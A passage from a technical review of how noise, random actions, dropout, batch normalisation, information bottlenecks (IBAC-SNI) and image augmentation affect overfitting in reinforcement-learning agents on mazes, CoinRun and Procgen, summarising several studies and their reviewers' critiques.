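In the empty rooms, random starts raised test scores a little, but the agents still learned the random signs almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave very similar results, both alone and combined with random starts. In the mazes with blocks, the combination made it harder to memorise large numbers of random levels, but in the tunnel mazes it made no significant difference to training scores. Test scores improved in these harder mazes, but serious overfitting remained. The study gives these results as bar charts, so the improvements are hard to state precisely.

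The noise probably had so little effect on memorisation because it left the layout of each maze recognisable. The agent only has to learn one extra skill, reaching an object from anywhere in the room, and it can use that skill equally well with memorised rewards.

A related experiment by Zhang, Ballas and Pineau fits this explanation. They randomised rewards in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the pole's angle into three ranges and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each range by a random number fixed by the training seed. With one seed, the agent learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, it ignored them and learned the real task, but its performance collapsed when all three ranges had random rewards. The researchers attributed this to limited capacity. But the agent also had little chance of knowing which seed it was on, because it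 saw only the position and speed of the cart and pole, whereas a maze's layout identifies the level at every step.

### Why noisy tests miss overfitting

Randomness can also be used to test for overfitting, by training an agent without noise and then checking whether its score drops when noise is added to its training levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tried this with sticky actions, with random starts, and with both. In the empty rooms, agents that failed on unseen levels still scored well in all three tests.

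To find out why, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues examined tunnel-maze episodes that they considered representative. An agent trained on only 10 levels coped with sticky actions in a maze it knew. When a sticky action took it off course, it was still next to its usual route, in a position it had probably visited during training. They call this a "soft" lookup table because the agent's memorised answers still work after small disturbances. When it started from a distant square in the same maze, the agent got stuck in a corner and finished with −1.34.

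Random starts therefore revealed this agent's memorisation, but they did not reveal that of an agent trained on 1,000 levels with random signs. The second agent had learned to navigate, so it could reach the objects from any square. But it had also memorised which objects were good in each training maze, which did not help it in other mazes.

Making the actions stickier did not improve the test. Even at a stickiness of 0.99, the agents' scores on their training levels fell only slightly, because this kind of stickiness repeats the action the agent *chose* one step earlier, which is usually still a sensible move in a maze. If the environment instead repeats the action it last *executed*, a stickiness of 0.99 leaves the agent standing still for almost the whole episode, so every agent fails, whether or not it has overfitted. With both versions, the curve of score against stickiness looked almost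 the same for agents trained on 10 levels as for those trained on 10,000, although their performance on unseen mazes was very different.

With enough training levels, the noisy tests agreed with the test on unseen levels. In the empty rooms 100 levels were enough, but the tunnel mazes needed more than 1,000. Finding the right number for a new task requires running the test on unseen levels, which makes the noisy tests unnecessary.

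Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also varied starting states in the ball-throwing task Thrower, this time testing on unseen seeds. Making the range of starting states 20 times wider barely changed the scores. The agent trained on one seed scored −101.1 with both ranges, and the agent trained on five seeds went from −52.8 to −53.9. Training on five seeds instead of one made a far larger difference than widening the range of starting states.

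### Random actions in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the character starts at the left of the level and the coin is at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and collecting the coin gives the only reward. The agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image centred on the character, with its speed painted into one corner.

To compare regularisers, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on 500 fixed levels. Episodes average about 100 steps, so an agent plays each level about 5,000 times in a standard run of 256 million steps. They used IMPALA-CNN, a deeper network than the standard one. Without extra regularisation, it solved 99.2 per cent of the training levels and 80.3 per cent of unseen ones. With 2,000 training levels, it solved 90.9 per cent of unseen levels.

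They tried four regularisers from supervised learning:

- L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, worked best with a weight of $10^{-4}$.
- Dropout worked best when it switched off 10 per cent of activations, but it reduced the generalisation gap less than L2 did.
- Data augmentation covered parts of each image with randomly coloured rectangles.
- Batch normalisation rescales the activations in each layer using their mean and variance over the current batch of data.

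All four improved performance on unseen levels, but the two ways of adding random behaviour improved it more. In one, the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. The other raises PPO's entropy bonus above its usual weight of 0.01, which makes the policy itself more random. Each of these two methods gave a similar improvement on its own. Cobbe and colleagues plotted the scores without printing the numbers, so the size of the advantage can only be estimated from the charts.

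The agents with random actions trained for 512 million steps because they learned more slowly, while the L2 agents trained for 256 million. The extra steps could have affected the ranking against L2, but they are unlikely to explain the improvement over the unregularised agent, which began to overfit after about 200 million steps. Each setting also had only three runs.

Combining data augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 worked only slightly better than using the best of them alone, which suggests that they address similar causes of overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining random actions or a large entropy bonus with the other regularisers, and could not say why. Igl and colleagues later got better results on CoinRun with selective noise and an information bottleneck.

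### Why the two studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the experiments tested different things. When the signs of the rewards are random, there is no general rule to learn, so no regulariser could produce a good test score. At best, it could make the training levels harder to memorise. CoinRun has general rules, such as jumping over obstacles, and a regulariser can help the agent learn them without making memorisation impossible. Random starts and sticky actions also raised test scores somewhat in the mazes. In the empty rooms with ordinary rewards, agents trained on 1,000 levels already scored 2.0 out of 2.1, so there was little room for improvement.

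The range of states that an agent visits may also matter. As a CoinRun agent improves, its choice of actions becomes less random and it tends to run through each level in much the same way. If the environment replaces one action in ten with a random one, a typical episode contains about ten random moves. The character then lands in different places, meets moving obstacles at different times and has to recover from mistakes. The agent sees many more images of each level, and a background detail that coincided with the right moment to jump no longer does so reliably.

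An empty room offers less variety. It has 81 squares, and each of the four objects other than the key is either still there or gone, so each level has at most $81 \times 2^4 = 1{,}296$ states. An agent probably sees many of them early in training, before its behaviour settles. The clean map also has no textures or colours that could mislead the agent. This explanation is plausible, but neither study measured how many states its agents visited.

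Some of the improvement from the entropy bonus may come from the agent acting more randomly during the test. A character stuck in front of an obstacle might get past it with a random jump. Keshari's results in the Procgen game miner show how large this effect can be. However, generic randomness can provably fail, so it isn't a general solution.

### Random actions and the direction of learning

Song, Du and Jackson (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, looked at what random actions do to the updates during training. Each update follows a gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that most quickly increases return. On a limited set of levels, this direction can differ from the one that would help on new levels. They measured the agreement by the cosine similarity of the two gradients,

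$$\frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|\,\|g_{\text{test}}\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The test gradient served only as a measurement.

In the first, artificial task, a fixed neural network with random weights served as the environment, and levels differed only in their starting state. Random actions and sticky actions both increased the similarity and improved test performance. On CoinRun, replacing 10 per cent of actions with random ones had the same effects.

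A simplified calculation suggests a reason. Suppose an episode lasts one step, and with probability $\alpha$ the action comes from a uniform distribution $u$ instead of the policy. If the learning algorithm treats the random action as the agent's own, those steps contribute

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim u}\big[r(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

to the gradient. When every action earns about the same positive reward $r$, this is approximately $-\alpha r\,\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,\pi)$, so each update pulls the policy towards choosing uniformly at random. An entropy bonus has a similar effect, because it penalises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u)$, the same divergence with its arguments swapped. This may be why the two methods gave similar improvements on CoinRun. The calculation doesn't apply if the algorithm records the action the agent chose and treats the replacement as part of the environment.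 Random actions then make the outcome less predictable but add no direct pull towards uniform choice.

Song, Du and Jackson also found that the best values of other training settings depended on how much randomness there was:

- **Discount factor.** In the artificial task, giving more weight to distant rewards improved generalisation when the environment was random and worsened it when the environment was deterministic. On CoinRun, more random actions narrowed the range of discount factors that gave good test scores. In a maze game that requires memory, they helped at the higher discount factors.
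- **Batch size.** Small batches often help supervised networks generalise, but this did not hold on CoinRun with random actions. Very small batches made the updates so noisy that the similarity between the gradients was negligible. Large batches made the similarity fluctuate more, and the range of workable sizes was narrower than without random actions.
- **Batch normalisation.** It changed the overall size of the network's weights, while random actions had no significant effect on it. Using both increased the gradient similarity slightly.

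These interactions might explain why Cobbe and colleagues had trouble combining random actions with other regularisers. Settings that suit an agent without noise may be poor for one with noise, so a fair test of a combination would have to retune them. The evidence that gradient similarity is the underlying cause is weaker, because it is a correlation and because, in one experiment with artificial rewards of varying complexity, the similarity fell steadily in the same way while test performance varied.

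### Later work on the range of states

Since the early maze and CoinRun studies, researchers have looked more closely at the states an agent visits. *Bad Habits* (Suau and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term policy confounding for what happens when an agent keeps following the same routes and picks up cues that predict the right action only on those routes. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes the resulting failures from failures on new levels, because an agent can fail this way in its training environment as soon as something pushes it off its usual path.

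Visiting more states can also help on new levels, but random actions are a crude way to do it. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and tested them from another. The agents stored a separate value for every square and action, without a neural network. Those that explored by taking random actions learned the training task but did worst from the new corner, and their results varied widely between runs. Those that favoured actions they had rarely tried reliably found the best route from the new corner. An occasional random step seldom takes an agent far from its usual path, much as sticky actions seldom took agents anywhere unfamiliar in the mazes.

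Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) use a small example in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* to explain why seeing unneeded states in the training levels helps an agent on new ones. The agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped map. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm. If the agent sees only the best route in each level, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, and a PPO agent fails when the colour is new. If it also sees the other arms in every colour, the colour no longer predicts the right move. The agent could still memorise an answer for each combination of colour and position, but the general rule is now easier to learn. Wider coverage can therefore improve generalisation even when the level remains recognisable.

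Their method, Explore-Go, is a more thorough kind of random start. At the beginning of each training episode, a separate exploration policy moves the agent around the level for a random number of steps. The agent then tries to solve the level from there and learns only from this second part. Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go in Four Rooms, a grid world in which the doorways, goal and starting position vary. After training on 200 levels, both DQN and PPO agents did better on new levels with Explore-Go than without it, even though the exploration steps counted towards the same total number of steps. PPO did so despite doing worse on the training levels.

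A DQN agent that kept exploring throughout training visited more of the possible states and actions than one with Explore-Go, but it did worse on new levels and estimated future return less accurately. An agent that reaches a rarely visited state while exploring has little experience of what follows and may learn a wrong value for that state. Explore-Go avoids much of this problem by letting the agent continue playing from each new position. The experiments do not fully separate the benefit of wider coverage from that of more accurate values, and most of the tasks involve reaching a particular place or position.

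## CoinRun again: selective noise injection and the information bottleneck actor-critic

Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining random actions with other regularisers on CoinRun and could not say why. Igl and colleagues proposed an explanation for problems with a related kind of randomness, the noise that dropout, batch normalisation and a VIB add inside the network. In supervised learning, this noise affects only what the network learns from each example, but in reinforcement learning it also affects how the agent acts and how it evaluates its actions, which can slow or stop learning.

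The remedy, selective noise injection (SNI), switches the noise off wherever it doesn't help to regularise the agent. The information bottleneck actor-critic (IBAC) is a version of the VIB for actor-critic agents. The combined method, IBAC-SNI, did better on unseen CoinRun levels than any other agent in the experiment, but each agent had only three training runs.

### How noise inside the network disrupts training

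An actor-critic agent updates its policy $\pi$ with data that a rollout policy $\pi_{\text{roll}}$ has collected. It estimates the gradient as

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{roll}}}\left[\sum_t \rho_t\, A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{roll}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad A_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward, $V$ is the critic and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Noise can enter in three places:

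- The rollout policy $\pi_{\text{roll}}$ chooses the actions. Noise can make it choose bad ones, and an agent that dies early collects no data from the rest of the level.
- The importance weight $\rho_t$ corrects for the difference between the policy that acted and the policy that is now learning. If the noise differs between the two, the weight varies even when the network hasn't changed.
- The advantage $A_t$ depends on two outputs of the critic. Noise in either can make a good action look bad. The critic also learns from its own estimate $V(s_{t+1})$, so the noise gets into its training target as well.

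Small amounts of noise can have large effects. If noise has a 1 per cent chance of causing a fatal mistake at each step, the agent survives a 100-step level only 37 per cent of the time. For the critic, suppose an action's true advantage is 0.2 and each of the two value estimates has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated advantage then has the wrong sign about 39 per cent of the time, and each update that uses the wrong sign makes a good action less likely.

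Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, examined the importance weights in detail. They passed the same state through an untrained network twice, each time with a new dropout mask, the random choice of activations to set to zero. In a small network with four possible actions, the most probable action differed between the two passes 18 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of activations were dropped, and 60 per cent of the time when half were dropped. An untrained network gives all actions similar probabilities, so the most probable one changes easily, but Hausknecht and Wagener report that the effects of changing masks grow during training.

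In PPO, such a mismatch interferes with clipping. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.50 under the mask used in the rollout and has 0.35 under the mask used in the update. The ratio is 0.7 before any learning. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this is outside the clipping range, so if the action had a negative advantage, it contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Some versions of PPO also stop updating when the new policy has moved too far from the old one, and with dropout they often stopped at once and learned nothing.

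Hausknecht and Wagener's solution is to save each mask during the rollout and reapply it in the update. They call this consistent dropout, and it gives an unbiased gradient because the mask can count as part of the agent's action. They tested it with PPO and with A2C, an actor-critic method without clipping, on simulated robots. The scores below are for 10 per cent dropout, as a fraction of what the same algorithm achieved without dropout:

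| Task | A2C, new masks | A2C, saved masks | PPO, new masks | PPO, saved masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Hopper | 0 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

The agents with saved masks still used dropout while acting, so on these tasks mismatched weights caused most of the drop in performance and noisy behaviour caused little. Training and testing used the same environment, so we can't tell from this experiment whether dropout helps on new levels.

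An easier solution is to turn off dropout. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) and *Tulu 3* (2024), which both describe training language models with PPO, recommend this so that the ratio starts at 1.

Erratic behaviour can sometimes help. Cobbe and colleagues found that random actions were among the best regularisers on CoinRun, and Hausknecht and Wagener found that PPO sometimes did better on Atari games with a little mismatched dropout, probably because it made the agent's choices more varied. Noise in the rollouts can improve or degrade the data, depending on how much harm a wrong move does.

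### Selective noise injection

SNI needs a way to suspend the noise temporarily. Let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar V$ be the policy and critic with their internal noise suspended. The policy $\bar\pi$ still draws its actions from a set of probabilities, but those probabilities no longer fluctuate. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent collects rollouts with $\bar\pi_{\text{roll}}$.
2. It computes the advantages, and trains the critic, with $\bar V$.
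3. It computes the policy gradient twice from the same data, once with the noise suspended and once with it switched on.
4. It updates the policy with a weighted average of the two gradients.

If $\mathcal{G}(\pi_{\text{roll}}, \pi, V)$ stands for the gradient above, the average is

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{SNI}} = \lambda\, \mathcal{G}(\bar\pi_{\text{roll}}, \bar\pi, \bar V) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{G}(\bar\pi_{\text{roll}}, \pi, \bar V).$$

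The term with $\bar\pi$ has steadier importance weights, which matters most early in training, before the network has adapted to its own noise. The term with $\pi$ provides the regularisation, but it still trains a noisy policy on data that a noise-free policy collected. SNI therefore removes the noise from the rollouts and the critic but only reduces the problem with the importance weights.

How to suspend the noise depends on the regulariser. With a VIB, the encoder passes on the mean $\mu(s)$ instead of a random sample. With dropout, one could switch the masks off and rescale the activations, but Igl and colleagues got better results by keeping one mask for a whole rollout and all the updates that use its data. They took this from the CoinRun code of Cobbe and colleagues, which contains a form of consistent dropout that Cobbe and colleagues don't mention in their paper, as Hausknecht and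 Wagener also noticed. Setting $\lambda = 1$ therefore removes all internal noise from a VIB agent, while a dropout agent still gets a new mask for every rollout.

With $\lambda = 0$, the agent collects data without noise and makes all its updates with noise. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) used this arrangement, though not to test SNI. Liu and colleagues regularised only the policy network and applied dropout and batch normalisation only during updates. Across nine simulated robot tasks and four algorithms, batch normalisation reduced the final return in 67 per cent of cases and dropout in 44 per cent, while L2 regularisation never did. Nearly all the harm occurred in algorithms that, like PPO, learn only from recent data. In TRPO, PPO's predecessor, dropout prevented updates because the difference in masks alone changed the policy by more than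 the permitted amount. Noise-free rollouts and a noise-free critic are evidently not enough to prevent harm in these algorithms. Liu and colleagues also found that regularising the critic usually didn't help, which fits SNI's use of a noise-free critic. They too tested agents in the training environment.

The mixture has no derivation. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Igl and colleagues' paper called it ad hoc and asked for comparisons with alternatives, such as a dropout probability that changes during training. The published results cover only $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, so they don't show that averaging the two gradients is a particularly good way to limit the noise.

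### Building a bottleneck into an actor-critic agent

Early in training, an agent has seen only the states near the start of each level, and its critic is inaccurate. With so little variety, many features of the observation correlate with success by chance. Igl and colleagues expected a bottleneck to steer the network towards simpler, more general features from the beginning.

Some evidence suggests that these early features matter later. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes over the CIFAR-10 photographs and altered the data during the first 1,000 passes, for instance by starting with a small subset and gradually adding the rest. The remaining 1,500 passes used the full, correct data. Accuracy on the training images hardly suffered, but accuracy on new images was permanently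 lower.

To add a bottleneck, Igl and colleagues had to find a counterpart to the label in supervised learning. A classifier learns by raising $\mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid x)]$, the average log-probability of the correct label. Ignoring the importance weights, an actor-critic agent follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $d$ is the distribution of states it visits. If the recorded states, actions and advantages count as fixed data, this is the gradient of

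$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

which is also an average log-probability. The actions take the place of labels, and each has a weight equal to its advantage.

Igl and colleagues then treat $d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$, divided by a constant that makes it sum to 1, as the distribution of the training data, and apply the VIB to it. With an encoder $p(z \mid s)$ and a decoder $q(a \mid z)$ that outputs action probabilities, the loss becomes

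$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a) \log q(a \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big],$$

with the same prior $r(z)$ as in an ordinary VIB.

This derivation is an analogy, not a proof, because advantages are often negative and probabilities can't be. Exact advantages also average to zero in every state, which would make the constant zero. The loss is still usable because it amounts to a standard policy-gradient loss plus an information penalty averaged over the states the agent visits.

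The full IBAC loss adds the usual terms for the critic and the entropy bonus:

$$L_{\text{IBAC}} = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda_V L_{\text{critic}} - \lambda_H H + \beta L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The critic also takes the code as its input. For the entropy bonus, $H$ is the average entropy of $q(a \mid z)$, the distribution over the agent's actions given the code. The entropy of the overall policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ would be misleading. Suppose noise in the code sends the agent left half the time and right half the time, but each individual code leads to a definite choice. The overall policy has 1 bit of entropy, yet with the noise suspended the agent always goes the same way and stops exploring. The modified bonus does not reward this randomness.

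### What remains of the bottleneck when λ = 1

When $\lambda = 1$, every part of training uses the mean $\mu(s)$, and the standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ no longer affects the agent's behaviour. It appears only in the information penalty, which is lowest when $\sigma = 1$. Training can therefore set $\sigma = 1$ without worsening the rest of the loss. This leaves a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2$ for each dimension of the bottleneck, which is an L2 penalty on that layer's activations. The code that Igl, Ciosek and colleagues released as *IBAC SNI* implements the $\lambda = 1$ agent with this L2 penalty and no noise-producing encoder.

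An L2 penalty makes the codes smaller but does not limit how much information they carry, because without noise the decoder can tell two codes apart however close they are. Comparing $\lambda = 0.5$ with $\lambda = 1$ therefore shows whether noise adds anything beyond the effect of keeping activations small. The comparison only partly separates noise from compression, because noise could help by limiting information or by giving the decoder more varied inputs to train on. The two agents also differ in that the implementation draws 12 random codes per state at $\lambda = 0.5$, which has no equivalent at $\lambda = 1$.

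Even with $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent acts on the noise-free mean during rollouts, so the noise affects the network during updates but doesn't limit the information that reaches the agent's actions.

### A classification test with few examples

Igl and colleagues first tested the bottleneck without reinforcement learning, on an artificial classification task. Each example is a row of 100 numbers containing two patterns that indicate which of five classes it belongs to. One pattern fills the row and has noise added. The other is 20 numbers long and is pasted over part of the row at one of three positions. The short patterns are the same in training and testing, but the long ones differ. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, so their test loss reflects how much they relied on the long patterns.

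The experiment varied the number of training examples from 64 to 2,048 and the number of long patterns per class from 2 to 64. With fewer long patterns, each one applies to more examples, so a model is more likely to rely on them. Weight decay (L2 regularisation), dropout and no regularisation gave similar results. The VIB had a lower test loss than all three when there were few examples and when the long patterns were almost as widely applicable as the short ones. These results held over a range of regularisation strengths.

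Compression alone doesn't fully explain this result. Naming one of five classes takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits whether the network uses the long pattern or the short one, so an ideal bottleneck wouldn't favour either. A less efficient code that also identifies which of 64 long patterns is present could take up to $\log_2 320 \approx 8.3$ bits, so the penalty may make the network less likely to memorise long patterns one by one during training. Igl and colleagues didn't measure the information in the codes, so this remains a guess.

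### Multiroom

Multiroom is a grid world in which the agent has to pass through one, two or three connected rooms to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The agent sees the whole grid, with one pixel per square, and can turn, move forward, and open or close doors. Every episode has a new random layout, so there is no separate test set, and the agent can improve only if what it learns in one layout carries over to others.

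After 100 million steps, the IBAC-SNI agents reached the goal in 43 per cent of two-room layouts and 21 per cent of three-room layouts, averaged over 30 runs. The other agents solved fewer than 3 per cent of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. In single rooms, SNI slightly reduced performance, perhaps because a little extra randomness helps an agent find a nearby goal. The same randomness does more harm in longer layouts, where reaching the goal takes many correct moves in a row.

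The NeurIPS reviewer who called the mixture ad hoc also noted that Igl and colleagues presented SNI as a way to reduce variance, yet in Multiroom it had the highest variance of all. SNI aims to reduce the variance of individual gradient estimates, whereas the plot showed the variation between runs, which is small when every run fails. That variation still affects how to interpret the averages, because a success rate of 43 per cent might mean that all runs learned the task moderately well, or that fewer than half learned it well and the rest hardly at all.

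The same reviewer observed that IBAC without SNI was still improving when training stopped, while IBAC-SNI had levelled off, and thought that plain IBAC would probably have overtaken IBAC-SNI with more training. If so, SNI made the agent learn faster without improving its final performance, a possibility the experiment can't rule out.

It is also unclear how much the information penalty contributed. Igl and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$, and the smallest worked best in Multiroom, so a weaker penalty might have worked better. At $\beta = 10^{-6}$, a code carrying 100 nats adds only 0.0001 to the loss.

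Methods other than a bottleneck can also improve performance on this task. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) used a similar Multiroom with up to four rooms. They periodically trained a fresh network to imitate the current agent, then continued training with the new network. This removes poor features left over from early training. It improved PPO's return across 12 runs, most clearly in layouts with more rooms.

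### New results on CoinRun

For CoinRun, Igl and colleagues used the code and the deeper IMPALA network of Cobbe and colleagues, with the same 500 training levels. They tested only on new levels of the highest difficulty. Since Cobbe and colleagues got their best results by combining regularisers, every agent in the main comparison used weight decay and data augmentation. The baseline used only these, and the others added batch normalisation, dropout or IBAC.

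Batch normalisation and dropout both made the agent worse than the baseline on unseen levels. SNI reduced the harm from dropout but didn't eliminate it. IBAC-SNI did clearly better than the baseline, and also better than IBAC without SNI. With IBAC, $\lambda = 0.5$ did better than $\lambda = 1$, so keeping activations small doesn't explain the whole benefit.

With dropout, $\lambda = 1$ led to the fastest learning, though all the dropout agents reached about the same final level. To find out why the two regularisers differed, Igl and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the policy that collected the data and the policy used in the updates. Suspending the noise lowered the divergence. With the noise on, it was much higher for dropout than for IBAC, probably because a VIB encoder, unlike a dropout layer, can learn to reduce its noise where precision matters. Of the three harms, they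 measured only this one, and only through a proxy. They didn't check how often noise ended episodes early or how much it disturbed the critic, another gap the reviewer pointed out.

IBAC did not prevent overfitting on its own. In agents trained without weight decay and data augmentation, SNI still helped. IBAC made learning faster, but performance on unseen levels began to fall as training went on. Igl and colleagues suggested that the bottleneck helps the agent find general features early, but that other regularisers are needed to keep the agent from memorising the training levels later. This fits the theory from supervised learning, since a short code doesn't stop the encoder from memorising.

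Another reviewer wrote that standard errors mean little with about five runs. The published Multiroom results average 30 runs, but the CoinRun results still come from three. The best evidence that noise in the bottleneck matters is the difference between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, so that difference needs confirmation. The conference's summary of the reviews of Igl and colleagues' paper described the remaining issues as minor. Two of the three reviewers raised their scores after reading the reply, and the final scores were 8, 7 and 6.

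### The conflict over batch normalisation

The most surprising CoinRun result was that an agent combining weight decay, data augmentation and batch normalisation did worst in Igl and colleagues' comparison, and did better without batch normalisation. The same combination had given Cobbe and colleagues their best result among the standard regularisers, and they reported a "significant performance boost" from batch normalisation alone. Both comparisons used 500 training levels and three runs, but the test levels differed in difficulty. Despite the disagreement, *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) still used batch normalisation in its baseline CoinRun agent.

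Igl and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation might interact badly with weight decay. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs, so halving all the layer's weights leaves the normalised outputs almost unchanged. Shrinking the weights through weight decay therefore no longer simplifies the network's function, but it does make each later update larger relative to the weights, which in effect raises the learning rate.

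Another explanation is that batch normalisation uses the current batch's mean and variance in training mode, but running averages from earlier batches in evaluation mode. These statistics are usually close in supervised learning because the data don't change, but in reinforcement learning the agent reaches new states as it improves, and the running averages lag behind.

Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026), in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, studied PPO agents that collect data in evaluation mode and update in training mode. In a task where the agent has to locate a small patch within a large medical image, the difference between the two versions of the policy grew as the agent's reward rose, until the reward collapsed. Keeping batch normalisation in evaluation mode throughout made training much more stable. The mismatch between modes distorts PPO's probability ratio,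 as changing dropout masks do. This explanation may apply less directly to the earlier CoinRun experiments, because Cobbe and colleagues' training workers used batch statistics.

Their solution resembles SNI but applies the two kinds of update one after the other. After each rollout, PPO makes some passes over the data in training mode and the rest in evaluation mode. With three passes, the last might be in evaluation mode, so that the agent collects its next data with a policy that has just trained in that mode. They tested this on six Procgen games with 500 training levels each. Ordinary batch normalisation had trouble mainly in CoinRun and Chaser, which resembles *Ms. Pac-Man*, and the two-phase method did best in both. In the other games, the method mostly made little difference. Across the six games, agents with batch normalisation generally outperformed those without it. Mohamad and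 colleagues report scores on unseen levels only for dropout, so their batch normalisation results concern stable training, not overfitting.

Wang, Sudun and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms*, found a related problem in algorithms that learn from a large store of old data. When the critic assessed the actor's latest actions, using batch normalisation in training mode led to inaccurate estimates and poor policies, while evaluation mode worked well. Larger batches made little difference, which suggests that random variation between batches was not the cause. Adding stored actions to the batch helped, because the critic had learned with statistics from those actions.

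Much of the trouble with batch normalisation therefore seems to come from using the wrong statistics rather than from noise, so its failure on CoinRun is weak evidence against noise as a regulariser. Dropout is a better test because it adds only random masks. Mohamad and colleagues found that agents with ordinary dropout generally did worse than agents without it, but agents with dropout and two-phase updates did better on both training and unseen Procgen levels. The generalisation gap was small to begin with, so the improvement may have come mostly from better learning. On the medical images, where overfitting was much stronger, dropout with two-phase updates also narrowed the gap. These results come from three runs per agent, and Mohamad and colleagues reported the better of two ways of dividing the passes, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

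## Procgen: random image changes and bottlenecks on the same sixteen games

Igl and colleagues chose IBAC-SNI's settings on a single game, CoinRun. Procgen contains a version of CoinRun and fifteen other games, so researchers can use it to check whether a method works more widely. IBAC-SNI's lead on CoinRun did not extend to Procgen as a whole, where on average it did about as well as plain PPO and in several games did much worse. Random changes to the image worked better when they left the right action unchanged. Some methods that use neither noise nor a bottleneck did better still.

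### The easy protocol

Most comparisons below use Procgen's easy setting, with the usual 200 training levels per game, 25 million training steps and a zero-shot test on unseen levels. The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image and has 15 possible actions. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues trained each method ten times per game and tested each agent over 100 episodes.

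The games award points on different scales, so Raileanu and colleagues divide each score by PPO's score in the same game and average the sixteen ratios. PPO therefore gets 100 per cent by definition. Each extra point raises the average more in games where PPO's score is low. In Heist, where the player collects keys to unlock doors, PPO scored only 2.4 on unseen levels. An extra point there raises the average about as much as ten extra points in the shooting game StarPilot, where PPO scored 24.7.

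### Three ways to randomise an image

Ordinary pixel noise changes each pixel independently. The methods in this comparison change the whole image in a structured way.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, put an extra convolutional layer in front of the agent's network. The layer computes each output pixel from a 3 × 3 patch of the image, using the same weights everywhere, and the program redraws those weights at random at every training iteration. The agent therefore receives the same scene in different colours and textures, with the objects in the same places. One time in ten, the layer passes the image through unchanged, because training on randomised images alone is difficult. Lee and colleagues also add a feature-matching penalty,

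$$\big\| h(f(s;\phi)) - h(s) \big\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the random layer with weights $\phi$, and $h$ is the output of the policy network's last hidden layer. The penalty trains the network to respond to the altered image as it does to the original. During testing, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random layers.

The random layer worked well when only appearances changed. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. The random layer raised its accuracy from 40 to 84 per cent. They also trained agents on a single CoinRun level and tested them on the same level with new backgrounds. PPO reached the coin in 35 per cent of attempts, PPO with coloured rectangles in 42 per cent, and PPO with the random layer and feature matching in 78 per cent. Dropout, L2 regularisation and batch normalisation didn't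 help.

Mixreg, which Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, introduced, overlays two randomly chosen frames like a double exposure:

$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda) s_j,$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. No action is clearly right for such an image, so mixreg mixes the training signal as well. It averages the two advantages with the same weights and uses the action from the more visible frame. The network learns to change its output gradually from one frame to the other. Small input noise also encourages smoothness, but only close to each frame. When Wang and colleagues mixed the frames without the training signals, some games showed no improvement over PPO. Their main tests used 500 training levels and six games, with three runs each. Mixreg clearly beat PPO there, while random crops, coloured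 rectangles and random convolutions sometimes did worse than PPO.

Raileanu and colleagues identified a reason why image changes can do harm. The agent collects its data with clean images. If the update then uses an altered image $f(s)$, PPO's probability ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

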